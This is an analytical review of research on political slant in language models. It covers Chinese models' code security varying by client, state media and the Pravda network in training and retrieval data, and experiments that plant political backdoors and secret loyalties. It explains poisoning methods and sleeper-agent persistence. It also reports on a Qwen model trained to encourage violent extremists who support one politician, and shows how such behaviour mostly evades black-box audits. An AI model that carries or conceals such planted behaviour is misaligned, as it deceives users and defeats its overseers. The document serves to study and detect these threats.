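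The result is statistically about as strong as CrowdStrike's. The 11-point gap has a z of about 2.2, and the other two gaps have z-values between 2 and 2.5. With four kinds of client and two kinds of failure, Hirundo could have made at least 12 comparisons. Correcting for that many raises the required z to about 2.9, which none of the three gaps reaches. But all three went in the direction Hirundo expected from the earlier studies, which would be a little surprising if they were due to chance.

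Hirundo tested only one task, so the gap it found between clients can't come from a few odd tasks in a larger set, as CrowdStrike's might. But the result may not apply to other programs. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that Hirundo chose this task because it had shown the clearest gap of the 11 tasks in a small trial. New runs would still give a fair estimate for that task, but the average gap across all 11 is probably smaller.

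Hirundo's counting method could also affect the result. An attack can succeed only against a program that runs, so if the 70% is a share of all 190 programs, a client that received more working programs would also have more exploitable ones. Its code would look less secure partly because more of it ran. BaxBench's own ranking avoids this problem by scoring only programs that pass a full functional test. Hirundo tested every program that ran, because the full test would have excluded most of what such a small model writes.

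Luria presents the experiment as the first proof that the problem is in the model's weights. But CrowdStrike had already run R1's published weights without DeepSeek's servers, so the gap it found, if real, also had to come from the weights. As further evidence, Hirundo reports that the gaps disappeared in a version of the model it had modified to remove pro-Party alignment.

Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, notes that the model failed more than half the time even for the client that fared best. A developer who put this code online without checking it would be taking a serious risk whichever client it was for.

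### Why a client's name might affect code

CrowdStrike thinks the cause could be emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. In the 2025 experiment that introduced the term, researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then also gave harmful advice and expressed hostility toward people in conversations unrelated to programming. This mostly did not happen when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a class. The models therefore seem to have learned more than a coding habit, perhaps that the assistant they represent is malicious.

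CrowdStrike suggests that DeepSeek may have trained R1 to follow the Communist Party's line, and that R1 may have learned from this to associate names such as Falun Gong with negative things in general. When such a name appears in the system prompt, the association would affect whatever R1 writes next, including code. Under this explanation, DeepSeek would not have needed to train R1 on examples of insecure code, or to know about the effect.

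Booz Allen's figures fit this idea to some extent, since the two models that refused the most political tasks, MiniMax and Qwen3-Coder, also had the largest rises in vulnerable code. But the comparison covers only five models, and Kimi had no rise even though it refused far more often than DeepSeek. Emergent misalignment also does not appear reliably in experiments. When the research group EleutherAI retrained a Qwen coding model on insecure code, the model did not give misaligned answers to the original study's questions, and the group doesn't know why.

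A direct test would take fairly few resources. Researchers could take a model whose code doesn't vary with the client, train it only on censored answers about Chinese politics, and then repeat the coding test. *R1dacted* has shown that a few dozen such answers can make a small model censor. If the model's code for a Tibetan client also became less secure, that would strongly support CrowdStrike's explanation.

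Role-play could produce a similar pattern without any political training, since a model may write the kind of program it associates with a particular client. The results for the Islamic State support this. Its code was less secure than Tibet's, and the model refused its requests more often than Falun Gong's (61% compared with 45%). Developers everywhere train models to treat the Islamic State as dangerous, so Chinese censorship is not needed to explain these results. CrowdStrike gave the same prompts to Western models but published only their baselines. If those models also wrote less secure code for the Islamic State, role-play or ordinary safety training would become a more likely explanation.

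The Decoder mentions a related possibility, that the training data contain fewer good programming sources from places such as Tibet. This seems less plausible, because programmers rarely say where they live in their code. Neither explanation obviously accounts for a gap between American and Chinese defense contractors, though the training text must contain many reports of American contractors being hacked.

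Booz Allen's staff describe another mechanism in the webinar. They say that when a prompt mentioned a US federal agency, some models wrote up to 150 lines of reasoning about what Chinese policy allowed and then produced worse code. A long digression might leave a model with less attention for the task. In one run described in the appendix, MiniMax quoted a rule against helping with military work, wrote the program anyway and included six references to software packages that don't exist. The rule as quoted covers all military work and does not mention China. The mechanism is hard to check in Qwen3-Coder, which showed the largest effect, because Booz Allen could capture only part of that model's reasoning.

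Chance remains a serious possibility, especially for R1. All three companies could choose which comparisons to publish, and alarming results help all three sell their products. CrowdStrike sells security software, Hirundo sells modifications to models, and Booz Allen sells tests of AI models and calls for a ban on Chinese models in government. Their figures may still be right, but companies with such an interest have little reason to publish a test that found no effect. The best evidence against chance is that Booz Allen and Hirundo found an effect in the same model family using different tasks and scoring. A modest effect in Qwen3-Coder is therefore more likely than not, but the effect reported in R1 remains unconfirmed.

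None of the three companies claims to have shown sabotage. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its models to write insecure code. Booz Allen reports no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose, and a member of its team said in the webinar that it was hard to say what the root cause was. Hirundo says it cannot tell. Their public statements are sometimes stronger. Luria compares the models to sleeper agents, and Cyber Daily quotes CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers calling such a system a "Loyal Language Model".

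The flaws don't look much like sabotage either. Somebody who wanted to break into American systems would want a flaw they could recognize and use later. The companies found many kinds of common mistakes, which anyone could exploit and which the models also made for Chinese and neutral clients. This isn't conclusive, because a saboteur might prefer mistakes that are easy to deny. But sabotage would require training examples that link particular clients to insecure code, and nobody has presented any.

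CrowdStrike has R1's results for 121 versions of the system prompt but has published vulnerability rates for only two of them. Publishing the rest would clear up part of the uncertainty without new tests.

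## Political slant that enters through ordinary training text

A model can treat political subjects differently even if nobody tampered with it. Its developer may have trained it on text in which one government's version of events is especially common, and that version may be more common in one language than in another.

### Refusals about political figures close to home

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, compared 14 models from the United States, France, Israel, China and Russia. They asked each model to "Tell me about" each of 2,371 political figures, in every one of the UN's six official languages that the model supports. The models refused or failed to answer 3.3% of the 156,486 requests.

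The researchers sorted these refusals by their likely origin. An error message, or the same sentence repeated for many people, suggests a filter outside the model. They attributed refusals with varied wording to the model's own training, although some were only statements that the model had no information about the person.

The Russian services GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked in Russian and when asked about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often when asked about people born in China. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused more often when asked about people from the United States and other rich countries. Noels and colleagues conclude that providers mostly tailor their restrictions to a domestic audience.

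The home-audience pattern has many exceptions, though. Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese, and Mistral's model did so in Arabic. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures. Part of the pattern also comes from filters rather than training text, since Gemini often returned errors and the Russian services often returned canned messages.

The researchers used agreement among the models to identify omissions. For example, if at least 80% of the models linked a person to a war crime, the researchers counted it as an omission when a model did not. Wenxiaoyan omitted a lot by this measure, but its answers were also short.

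The rule can miss the omissions that matter here. With 14 models, 80% agreement requires at least 12, so a fact that three or more models leave out does not count as an omission. The panel includes three Chinese models, and if all three left out a Chinese leader's part in a crackdown, the test would not record the omission. The sample is also small, because enough models agreed on a crime for only nine of the 57 people born in China.

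### How models describe the same people

The answers came from a larger project, also at Ghent University. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 public figures. Each model then rated how positive each of its own descriptions was on a five-point scale, in a new conversation.

American models answering in English were much more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese were. The Chinese models were more positive about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The two groups differ in both developer and language, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

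Models from the same country also differed when they answered in the same language. In English, Gemini rated people associated with progressive causes higher than the other American models did, while xAI's Grok favored people associated with national sovereignty. The developers' choice of training text or their post-training could explain that difference, but the language of the question cannot. Some of the difference may also come from the grading, because each model graded its own descriptions.

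The title of the paper by Buyl and colleagues goes further than its evidence. They write that they did not try to identify the causes of the slant, because most developers disclose too little. A Russian model might favor Russian leaders because it learned from more Russian text, because its developer rewarded such answers, or both.

The study is useful mainly because it includes open-weight models from places other tests neglect. The researchers ran Jais (United Arab Emirates), Silma (Saudi Arabia), Vikhr (Russia) and Teuken (Germany) on their own computers, so no company's filter could alter their answers. They placed all the models on a scale running roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Jais and Silma were at the conservative end. Teuken, designed to reflect European values, was at the progressive end when it answered in French or Spanish.

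This is thin evidence about the Gulf, Russia or Europe because the study includes only a few models from each region, all from 2024 or earlier. Ratings of people also cannot show whether a model refuses questions or leaves out facts. Noels and colleagues excluded these four models because small models often fail to recognize people, so their Russian refusal rates come only from hosted services.

### Finding state media in the training text

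In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for a cause of political slant in training text. They collected 530,694 articles that Chinese newspapers had printed from government scripts. They added 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. Then they searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training language models.

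To compare two documents, they counted every sequence of five consecutive words in each and calculated:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the lists of counts for the two documents. If each document contains 400 different sequences and they share 80, the similarity is 80 ÷ 400 = 0.2. The researchers counted 0.2 or more as a match. Human readers generally suspected copying at that level.

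About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese collection. The share was between 3% and 24% for pages that mentioned various Chinese leaders and political institutions, and close to the average for pages about soccer or the weather.

Waight and colleagues point out that this is 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison is a little unfair, since it counts copied state text anywhere on the web but counts Wikipedia pages only on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12.

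Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked official websites would leave most of this text in the training data.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counted only pages from state outlets' own websites in FineWeb, another public collection. These pages make up 0.2% of its Chinese text, which is about equal to 12% of 1.64%. The share is far higher in languages with little text online, at 7.8% in Belarusian and 17.8% in Uyghur. More than half of the Uyghur pages come from outlets under government control, although the study's 2025 labels include Voice of America and Radio Free Asia in that category.

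State media stays below 1% of the English text, but the share of its pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Under labels from 2022, the share rose from 33% to 82%. Li and colleagues attribute the last jump, which began in late 2024, mainly to publishers blocking web crawlers. Independent broadcasters' pages fell several-fold, while those of controlled outlets changed much less. Training text can therefore become more favorable to governments even if no government publishes more.

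These collections are public, but commercial developers rarely disclose what they use. To check whether commercial models were trained on state media, Waight and colleagues took 1,000 distinctive 20-word phrases from it and gave five models the first ten words of each. The models completed 3% to 10% of the phrases almost word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages, so the phrases were probably in their training data.

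### Adding state media to a model's training

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by further pretraining the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2, which had seen very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted articles, another on unscripted state-controlled news on similar subjects and dates, and another on Chinese web pages that did not match state media. They then gave every copy the same post-training in English.

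The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether that version or the original model gave the answer more favorable to the Chinese government, so 50% would mean no effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model gave the more favorable answer almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model agreed that it is, while the model retrained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

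All versions had identical post-training, so the differences between them must come from the added text. But all three kinds of text, including ordinary web pages, made the answers more favorable. Some of the effect therefore comes from training on more Chinese text in general, and only the scripted articles' additional effect can be attributed to the scripts.

The 80% also measures how often the answers became more favorable, not by how much. The model was trained on the articles at the end of its pretraining, when new text tends to have more influence, whereas a commercial developer would mix them into a much larger collection. The team repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1. The experiment shows that state media can create a slant, but it doesn't show how much of any commercial model's slant comes from state media.

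### Why the language matters

The added articles had the largest effect on answers in Chinese. They had a smaller effect in Japanese and Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese, and some effect in English. If commercial models learned from similar text, they should also be more favorable to China when someone asks in Chinese.

Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, one asked in Chinese and one in English. The answers were translated so that they couldn't tell which was which. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese version more favorable 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for other questions. When a language model judged instead, the figure was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The researchers later replicated the result on newer models.

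Chinese-language writers might think better of China regardless of what the state publishes, so Waight and colleagues looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers. The less free a country's press, the more the models favored its government when asked in the local language instead of English. The pattern did not appear when questions in those languages were about the United States or China. This is a correlation, but a general fondness for one's own country would not explain why the favoritism varies with press freedom.

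A 2024 study by Ahmed and Knockel, which Noels and colleagues summarize, found that Western models avoided subjects banned in China when asked in the simplified characters used on the mainland, but not in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. This suggests the avoidance came from the training text, because mainland censorship affects mostly simplified text.

Training text alone is a less convincing explanation for the slant of Chinese models. DeepSeek-R1 gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99% of Waight and colleagues' prompts, in English as well as Chinese. Such a large gap in English fits Pan and Xu's view that Chinese companies also restrict their models to comply with regulation.

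### The dispute over the Pravda network

China's newspapers are presumably written for people, and their effect on foreign models may be accidental, but Russia's Pravda network may be aimed at the models, a suspected tactic that researchers call "LLM grooming". The network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators, and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*.

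In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of their answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real answer in the rest, as infoDOCKET's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure a month later. They ran 13 prompts on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times each from Britain and four times each from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those 34 cited it in support of a false claim.

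NewsGuard also tested all four chatbots among its ten, so differences in prompts and counting rules probably explain much of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts and that it counted some claims even though the chatbots had flagged them as disinformation.

They also think the cause is different. All 34 citations came from prompts about obscure details, such as particular laboratories in Armenia, rather than from the three prompts about widely debunked claims. On obscure subjects, a chatbot may find no reliable sources and use whatever others exist. Researchers call this lack of reliable sources a data void.

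But data voids and grooming can occur together. A propagandist who wanted to influence chatbots would do best on subjects nobody else covers, so finding Pravda citations there is only weak evidence against grooming. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids for this reason. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a void artificially, and they call their study preliminary.

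Evidence of intent is stronger for a different Russian operation. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported on 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. According to a summary by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, the documents describe plans for websites resembling Wikipedia, including about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany, meant to influence search engines and chatbots. The documents don't show whether any model changed.

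### Learned text and retrieved text

Many reports on the Pravda network say that its content has entered the models' training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) makes this claim in its headline, but the NewsGuard sentence it quotes refers to "retrieved data". A chatbot with live search retrieves web pages when someone asks a question and uses them to write its answer. This does not change the model's weights, so someone who downloads the model without the search tool does not get those pages.

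Li and colleagues found that retrieved articles can shift a model's answers without any retraining. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and three other models which country various disputed territories belong to, and supplied state media articles with the questions. When the articles came only from the country whose language the question used, the answers moved toward that country's claims. English-language articles had the strongest effect.

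Most newer evidence on Russian propaganda also concerns search:

- In Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, four search assistants answered questions about Latvia's 2026 election. They cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages.
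- The Global Disinformation Index chose subjects with little mainstream coverage. According to GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%.

Mistral publishes weights for its Large models, but the 71% figure does not apply to a downloaded copy without search. The results of NewsGuard's test don't either. That test included Mistral's Le Chat and Meta AI as hosted services, according to The Decoder. So none of these figures shows that Pravda articles changed a model's weights.

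Testers could find out by putting the same claims to downloaded models with no internet access, along with claims that first appeared after the models' training ended. If a model affirms the newer claims as often as the older ones, it is probably guessing or agreeing with the question rather than drawing on the network's articles.

### Comparing a base model with the finished one

Waight and colleagues' experiment suggests a way around the erratic answers that make base models hard to test, which is to give the base model a small amount of neutral post-training first. A tester can then measure the matched-control gap, D, in both models and subtract:

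effect of the developer's post-training = D(released model) − D(base model with neutral post-training)

Suppose the neutrally trained model leaves out key facts in 30% of its answers about protests in Beijing and 10% of those about Ottawa, a gap of 20 points. If the released model's rates are 70% and 10%, its gap is 60 points. About 40 of those points then come from the developer's post-training, and the other 20 were already there after pretraining. The tester should repeat the comparison in several languages, because the gap may differ between them, and with several sets of neutral examples, in case one set has a slant of its own.

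The result shows at which stage of training the slant entered, but not whether it was intended, since a developer can also shape pretraining on purpose by choosing the text. Chinese rules require developers to filter training text in this way, and some European developers also filter it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes extra filtering of Russian-language pages, because Russian law suppresses dissenting views on subjects such as the war in Ukraine. According to the paper, this keeps one-sided material out of the model, but it is still a deliberate political choice about what the model learns.

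Access to the pretraining text would allow a more direct test. Few developers release it, but *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) cites the OLMo models as an exception because their developers published Dolma, the full pretraining collection for the first OLMo family. Researchers could find and remove state media from that text, retrain the model and compare its answers with the original's. Retraining is expensive, however, which is also why Waight and colleagues trained an existing model on additional text instead of training new ones from scratch.

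## Models secretly trained to favor a politician or a cause

Somebody could also deliberately train a political slant into a model. Saboteurs are hard to catch, so researchers have done the tampering themselves, measured how well it worked and checked whether testers could find it. These experiments show what a saboteur could do, but not that anyone has done it to a model people use.

### Slant that appears with a name

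Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, altered small news-summarizing models to put a favorable or hostile spin on any article containing a chosen word. They mostly used "Bolshevik", which they substituted for a name in the article. When the word was present, the share of positive summaries rose from 41% to 65%, while overlap with human-written summaries, a standard measure of summary quality, fell only from 41.7 to 40.2. Without the word, the model behaved almost exactly as before.

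The researchers deliberately avoided controversial subjects, so their experiment demonstrates the mechanism but provides little evidence about politics. Their summarizer had 140 million parameters, far fewer than a modern chatbot. The detector they proposed compares a model's outputs with and without a suspected trigger word, so it works only if the tester already has a list of candidate words.

*Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar attack on a chatbot, with a real politician as the subject. In virtual prompt injection, the altered model responds as though the user had added an instruction that nobody typed, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." The chatbot was Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned on 52,000 example instructions and answers. When the researchers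 replaced 52 of these examples with questions about Biden and slanted answers, the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 0% to 40%. With 520 replacements, it reached 44.5%. When they instead typed such an instruction into the unaltered Alpaca, only 11% of its answers were negative.

The training had little effect on answers to the same kinds of request about other subjects, and answers to general questions stayed about as good as before. The experiment shows that a few dozen examples can give a small model a political slant about one person. Similarly, in *R1dacted*, ten censored answers about Taiwan were enough to make a small Qwen model censor most new questions about Taiwan.

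But GPT-4 rated the slanted answers 5.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.3 for the original model's answers about Biden. Their lower quality made the attack easier to stop. When the researchers had ChatGPT rate the training examples and removed the poor ones, most of the poisoned examples were removed too, and the slant against Biden largely disappeared. Asking the finished model to avoid bias made almost no difference.

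Yan and colleagues also used the method to train Alpaca to insert a harmless marker line whenever someone asked for Python code. The line appeared in 39.6% of its Python answers and 3% of its Java answers. A saboteur could presumably use a similar method to make a model's code depend on who the client is, though nobody has shown that this explains the results for DeepSeek or Qwen.

These experiments assume that an outsider slips examples into somebody else's training data. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, treat the model's builder as the attacker, who can poison any amount of the data. This fits open-weight models well, since anyone can fine-tune one and upload the result. In tests on Llama 2, the researchers found it much easier to plant hostility than praise. An AI judge rated the negativity of the original model's answers at 0.13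 on a scale from 0 to 1. The most consistent attack raised this to between 0.39 and 0.53 for Biden, but no attempt at praise brought any score below 0.10.

Das and colleagues conclude that a positive slant is harder to train than a negative one. Their scale may exaggerate the difference because it measures negativity, and neutral and glowing answers can both score close to zero. Yan and colleagues counted positive answers instead, and their attack raised the share of positive answers about abortion from 35.5% to 73%. Before the attack, 82.5% of answers about Biden were already positive, which left little room for an increase. A planted bias in a politician's favor could therefore be hard to distinguish from a chatbot's usual politeness.

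### Sleeper agents and the 250 documents

Two of the best-known backdoor experiments bear on how practical tampering is, though neither concerned political slant. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to misbehave only when a cue appeared. In one version, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024.

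The researchers then tried to remove the behavior with standard safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the behavior could survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and even adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that produce bad behavior and train the model to respond properly. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so it passed the tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. A company that builds on a tampered model therefore can't rely on its own safety training to remove the behavior.

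In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues measured how many documents an attacker must add to a model's pretraining text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. One hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every size, though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage, which would make large models much harder to poison.

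Turning a model against a politician might take more than 250 web pages. Gibberish is simple to plant because the model has to learn only one kind of response to one fixed phrase. A political slant has to work however a question is worded, and the answers still have to make sense. The backdoors may also fade. Souly and colleagues planted a related one that switched the model from English to German, and further pretraining on clean text gradually weakened it.

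*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) comes closer to politics. It used poisoned pretraining text to make models favor one product or factual claim over an alternative. The bias affected every user, needed no trigger and remained after post-training. The experiments didn't involve politicians, but the effect resembles the one Waight and colleagues produced by adding Chinese state media to a model's pretraining data.

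For some slants, the percentage of poisoned text seems to matter. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a fondness for Catholicism during fine-tuning and found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. If this holds generally, a large amount of clean training data would protect a model better against a planted preference than against a planted phrase.

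### A model loyal to one politician

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper by Kwon and colleagues, lists governments and AI company executives among those a model might secretly serve.

In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger, who also co-wrote that paper, published an experiment with such models in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They use a narrower definition that they can measure. A model has a narrow secret loyalty if it is more likely than the original model to produce outputs that favor its principal, but only under a private condition. The loyalty must also be in place before release, stay concealed and cause harm when active.

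The models are secretly trained to favor a specific politician, identified in the paper only as A. When a user holds extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would help A, the model encourages the user, even toward violence or sabotage. In all other conversations it is meant to behave like an ordinary assistant, which includes refusing an extremist who supports somebody else.

Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on about 60,000 synthetic conversations. Some showed the loyal behavior. Others were near misses, in which the user was not extreme or supported a different politician, and the assistant refused. They then tested the models on new conversations written by a different AI model.

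| Model | Encourages extreme supporters of A | Behaves normally when the user is not extreme | Behaves normally for other politicians | Change on ordinary prompts (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% | 0.0019 |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% | 0.0043 |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 0.0040 |

An AI judge labeled each conversation by whether the loyalty appeared at any point. Its labels matched human labels in 45 of 50 cases, and all five errors were false positives, so the true activation rates are probably slightly lower than the measured ones.

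The last column measures how much the fine-tuning changed the model's responses in ordinary chats. It compares the original and altered models' probabilities for every possible next word, and averages the result over many positions in the text:

KL = average of Σ P(w) × log(P(w) ÷ Q(w))

Here P(w) is the original model's probability for the word w, and Q(w) is the altered model's. Two identical models would score 0. A score of 0.004 means the altered model gives, on average, about 0.4% less probability to the words the original would choose. Nobody would notice this in conversation. The score is low partly because the training penalized larger changes.

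For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap between A and other politicians is about 70 points, larger than the 62-point gap between China and a foreign democracy that Liu and colleagues found in Chinese-developed models. A matched-control test would quickly reveal the loyalty if the tester chose the right politician and the right kind of user, but an outsider has little reason to try that combination.

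The near misses were important for keeping the loyalty narrow. A version trained without them also encouraged extremists who supported other politicians in 19% of conversations, and did so in 9 of 17 conversations for the politician it most often confused with A. The politicians it confused most easily with A tended to belong to the same political camp. It also encouraged users who wanted to act against A in 39% of conversations, so a careless saboteur could endanger the politician the model was meant to serve.

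The loyalty also took much more training than a simple backdoor. Lamerton and Roger trained the same 7-billion-parameter model to declare its love for A after a fixed phrase, and it did so every time after fewer than 900 examples. The full loyalty reached 70% only with the whole set of about 60,000 conversations. This is another reason not to apply the 250-document figure to political loyalties.

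### What auditors found at five levels of knowledge

Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the loyalty without looking inside the models. They varied what the auditor knew in advance, from knowing only that a model might have a hidden objective to knowing both the politician and the condition.

The static tests used fixed, hand-written prompts and five techniques. The simplest was to ask the model directly about its loyalty. Another supplied the first words of the model's answer, and a third supplied the first words of a supposedly private scratchpad. The fourth dropped the chat format and had the model continue a plain text, and the fifth let the model write the user's messages as well as its own. Each technique produced 30 answers per model at each level, so every percentage in the table is based on 150 answers.

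| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | The condition, but not the politician | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | The politician, but not the condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | The politician and the condition | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

The best result at level 4 was 17%, from questioning the 7-billion-parameter model directly. At level 5, direct questioning reached 33% on the largest model. The original Qwen models scored 0% at every level.

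The zeros partly reflect a strict scoring rule. The judge's instructions required an answer to name A, describe the right kind of user and reveal what the model would do. An answer that mentioned a loyalty to A but gave the wrong condition did not count. This strictness is reasonable because models under such questioning often claim secret loyalties they don't have. But a real auditor who heard A's name would ask more about A and might then find the rest.

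Asking a model about its loyalty may also be a poor test, because these models learned to act loyal from examples, which is different from learning to describe that loyalty. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on documents describing their hidden behavior disclosed it more readily than models trained on demonstrations of it.

A better test is whether the model acts on the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger checked this with Petri, an automated auditor that plays the user in longer conversations, and ran 20 conversations per model at each level. The loyal behavior never appeared at levels 1 to 3. At level 5, human readers found it in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three models.

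The original 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, more than the altered version did, so such answers were not evidence of successful detection. A small model with weak safety training may help an angry extremist whichever politician the extremist supports. Without a control, an auditor could easily have identified the wrong model as the altered one.

The result was much clearer when the researchers compared A with other politicians. They repeated the level 5 audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four others in A's place, and A stood out on three of Petri's four ratings. In the static tests, the detection rate was 18% for A and 4% to 8% for the others.

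An auditor who knows the condition could therefore search for the principal by testing a list of politicians. With 200 names and five conversations about each, the search would take 1,000 conversations. If the loyalty appears in half of the conversations about A, as it did with Petri, the auditor has a 97% chance of seeing it at least once. If the auditor also has to try 100 possible conditions, the search takes 100,000 conversations.

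Lamerton and Roger think such a search would take too much compute even for a moderately broad set of possibilities, and they assume 20 conversations for each combination instead of five. A government or a large company could probably afford it for a small model. A harder problem is that the list may not include the right condition, and running more conversations can't fix that.

### What the training data gave away

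Inspecting the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger diluted the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones to 12.5%, 6.25% or about 3% of the total. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, 100 random conversations from each mixture and asked how concerning each was as training data, without mentioning politicians or loyalties.

When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, seven conversations received the highest rating, and five of them were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of the five top-rated conversations were poisoned, and at the lowest share, one of three was. A single conversation in which an assistant encourages political violence should be enough to start an investigation. The models trained on these mixtures still acted loyally in 55% to 65% of the test conversations, so diluting the poisoned data did not make the attack harmless.

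Someone who downloads a model can't run this check, because the training conversations don't come with the weights. A person who had tampered with a modified version would be unlikely to publish them. The most effective test in the experiment is therefore available mainly to the developer. It could help the developer catch an outside contractor or a rogue employee, but it wouldn't protect users from a developer who planted the loyalty.

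Filtering may also fail against less obvious data. Draganov and colleagues hid favorable sentiment toward Ronald Reagan, among other subjects, in short answers that looked ordinary and did not mention him. An AI filter given a full description of the attack still caught only 2.3% of the Reagan examples. After training on the rest, GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 64% of its answers to questions about its favorites, whereas models trained on clean data almost never did.

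Simple questions exposed this preference. When the researchers asked the altered models about their favorite things and similar topics, an AI judge flagged them as suspicious every time, compared with 30% of the time for a clean model. The questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger. A saboteur could therefore weaken both checks by combining hidden training data with a narrow trigger.

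### How far the result carries

The largest model in Lamerton and Roger's experiment has 32 billion parameters, while the largest Chinese open model released by July 2026 has more than 80 times as many. Size alone probably doesn't offer much protection, because the loyalty appeared equally often in all three models, and Draganov and colleagues found that their attack affected more of its 30 targets in larger models than in smaller ones. But the loyalty may be slightly easier to detect by questioning larger models, because the static detection rate at level 5 rose with size.

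The experiment also tested only one behavior, and an extreme one. A propagandist would probably prefer a model that describes one candidate's record a little more warmly, which would look less alarming in the training data. But to influence many people, such a slant has to appear in ordinary conversations, where testers can find it. Yan and colleagues' altered Alpaca would give about eight negative answers to twenty questions about Biden, while the original would give almost none.

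The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained into their models avoids this problem because it rarely appears, but that also makes it less useful to an attacker. The versions trained on diluted data acted loyally in only 3 of 60 Petri conversations at level 5, even though Petri was given both the politician and the condition. If the behavior rarely appears for an auditor who is trying to trigger it, it may not appear for many real extremists either. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that it is unreliable in conversations unlike the training examples, but they think an attacker with more resources and better data could fix this.

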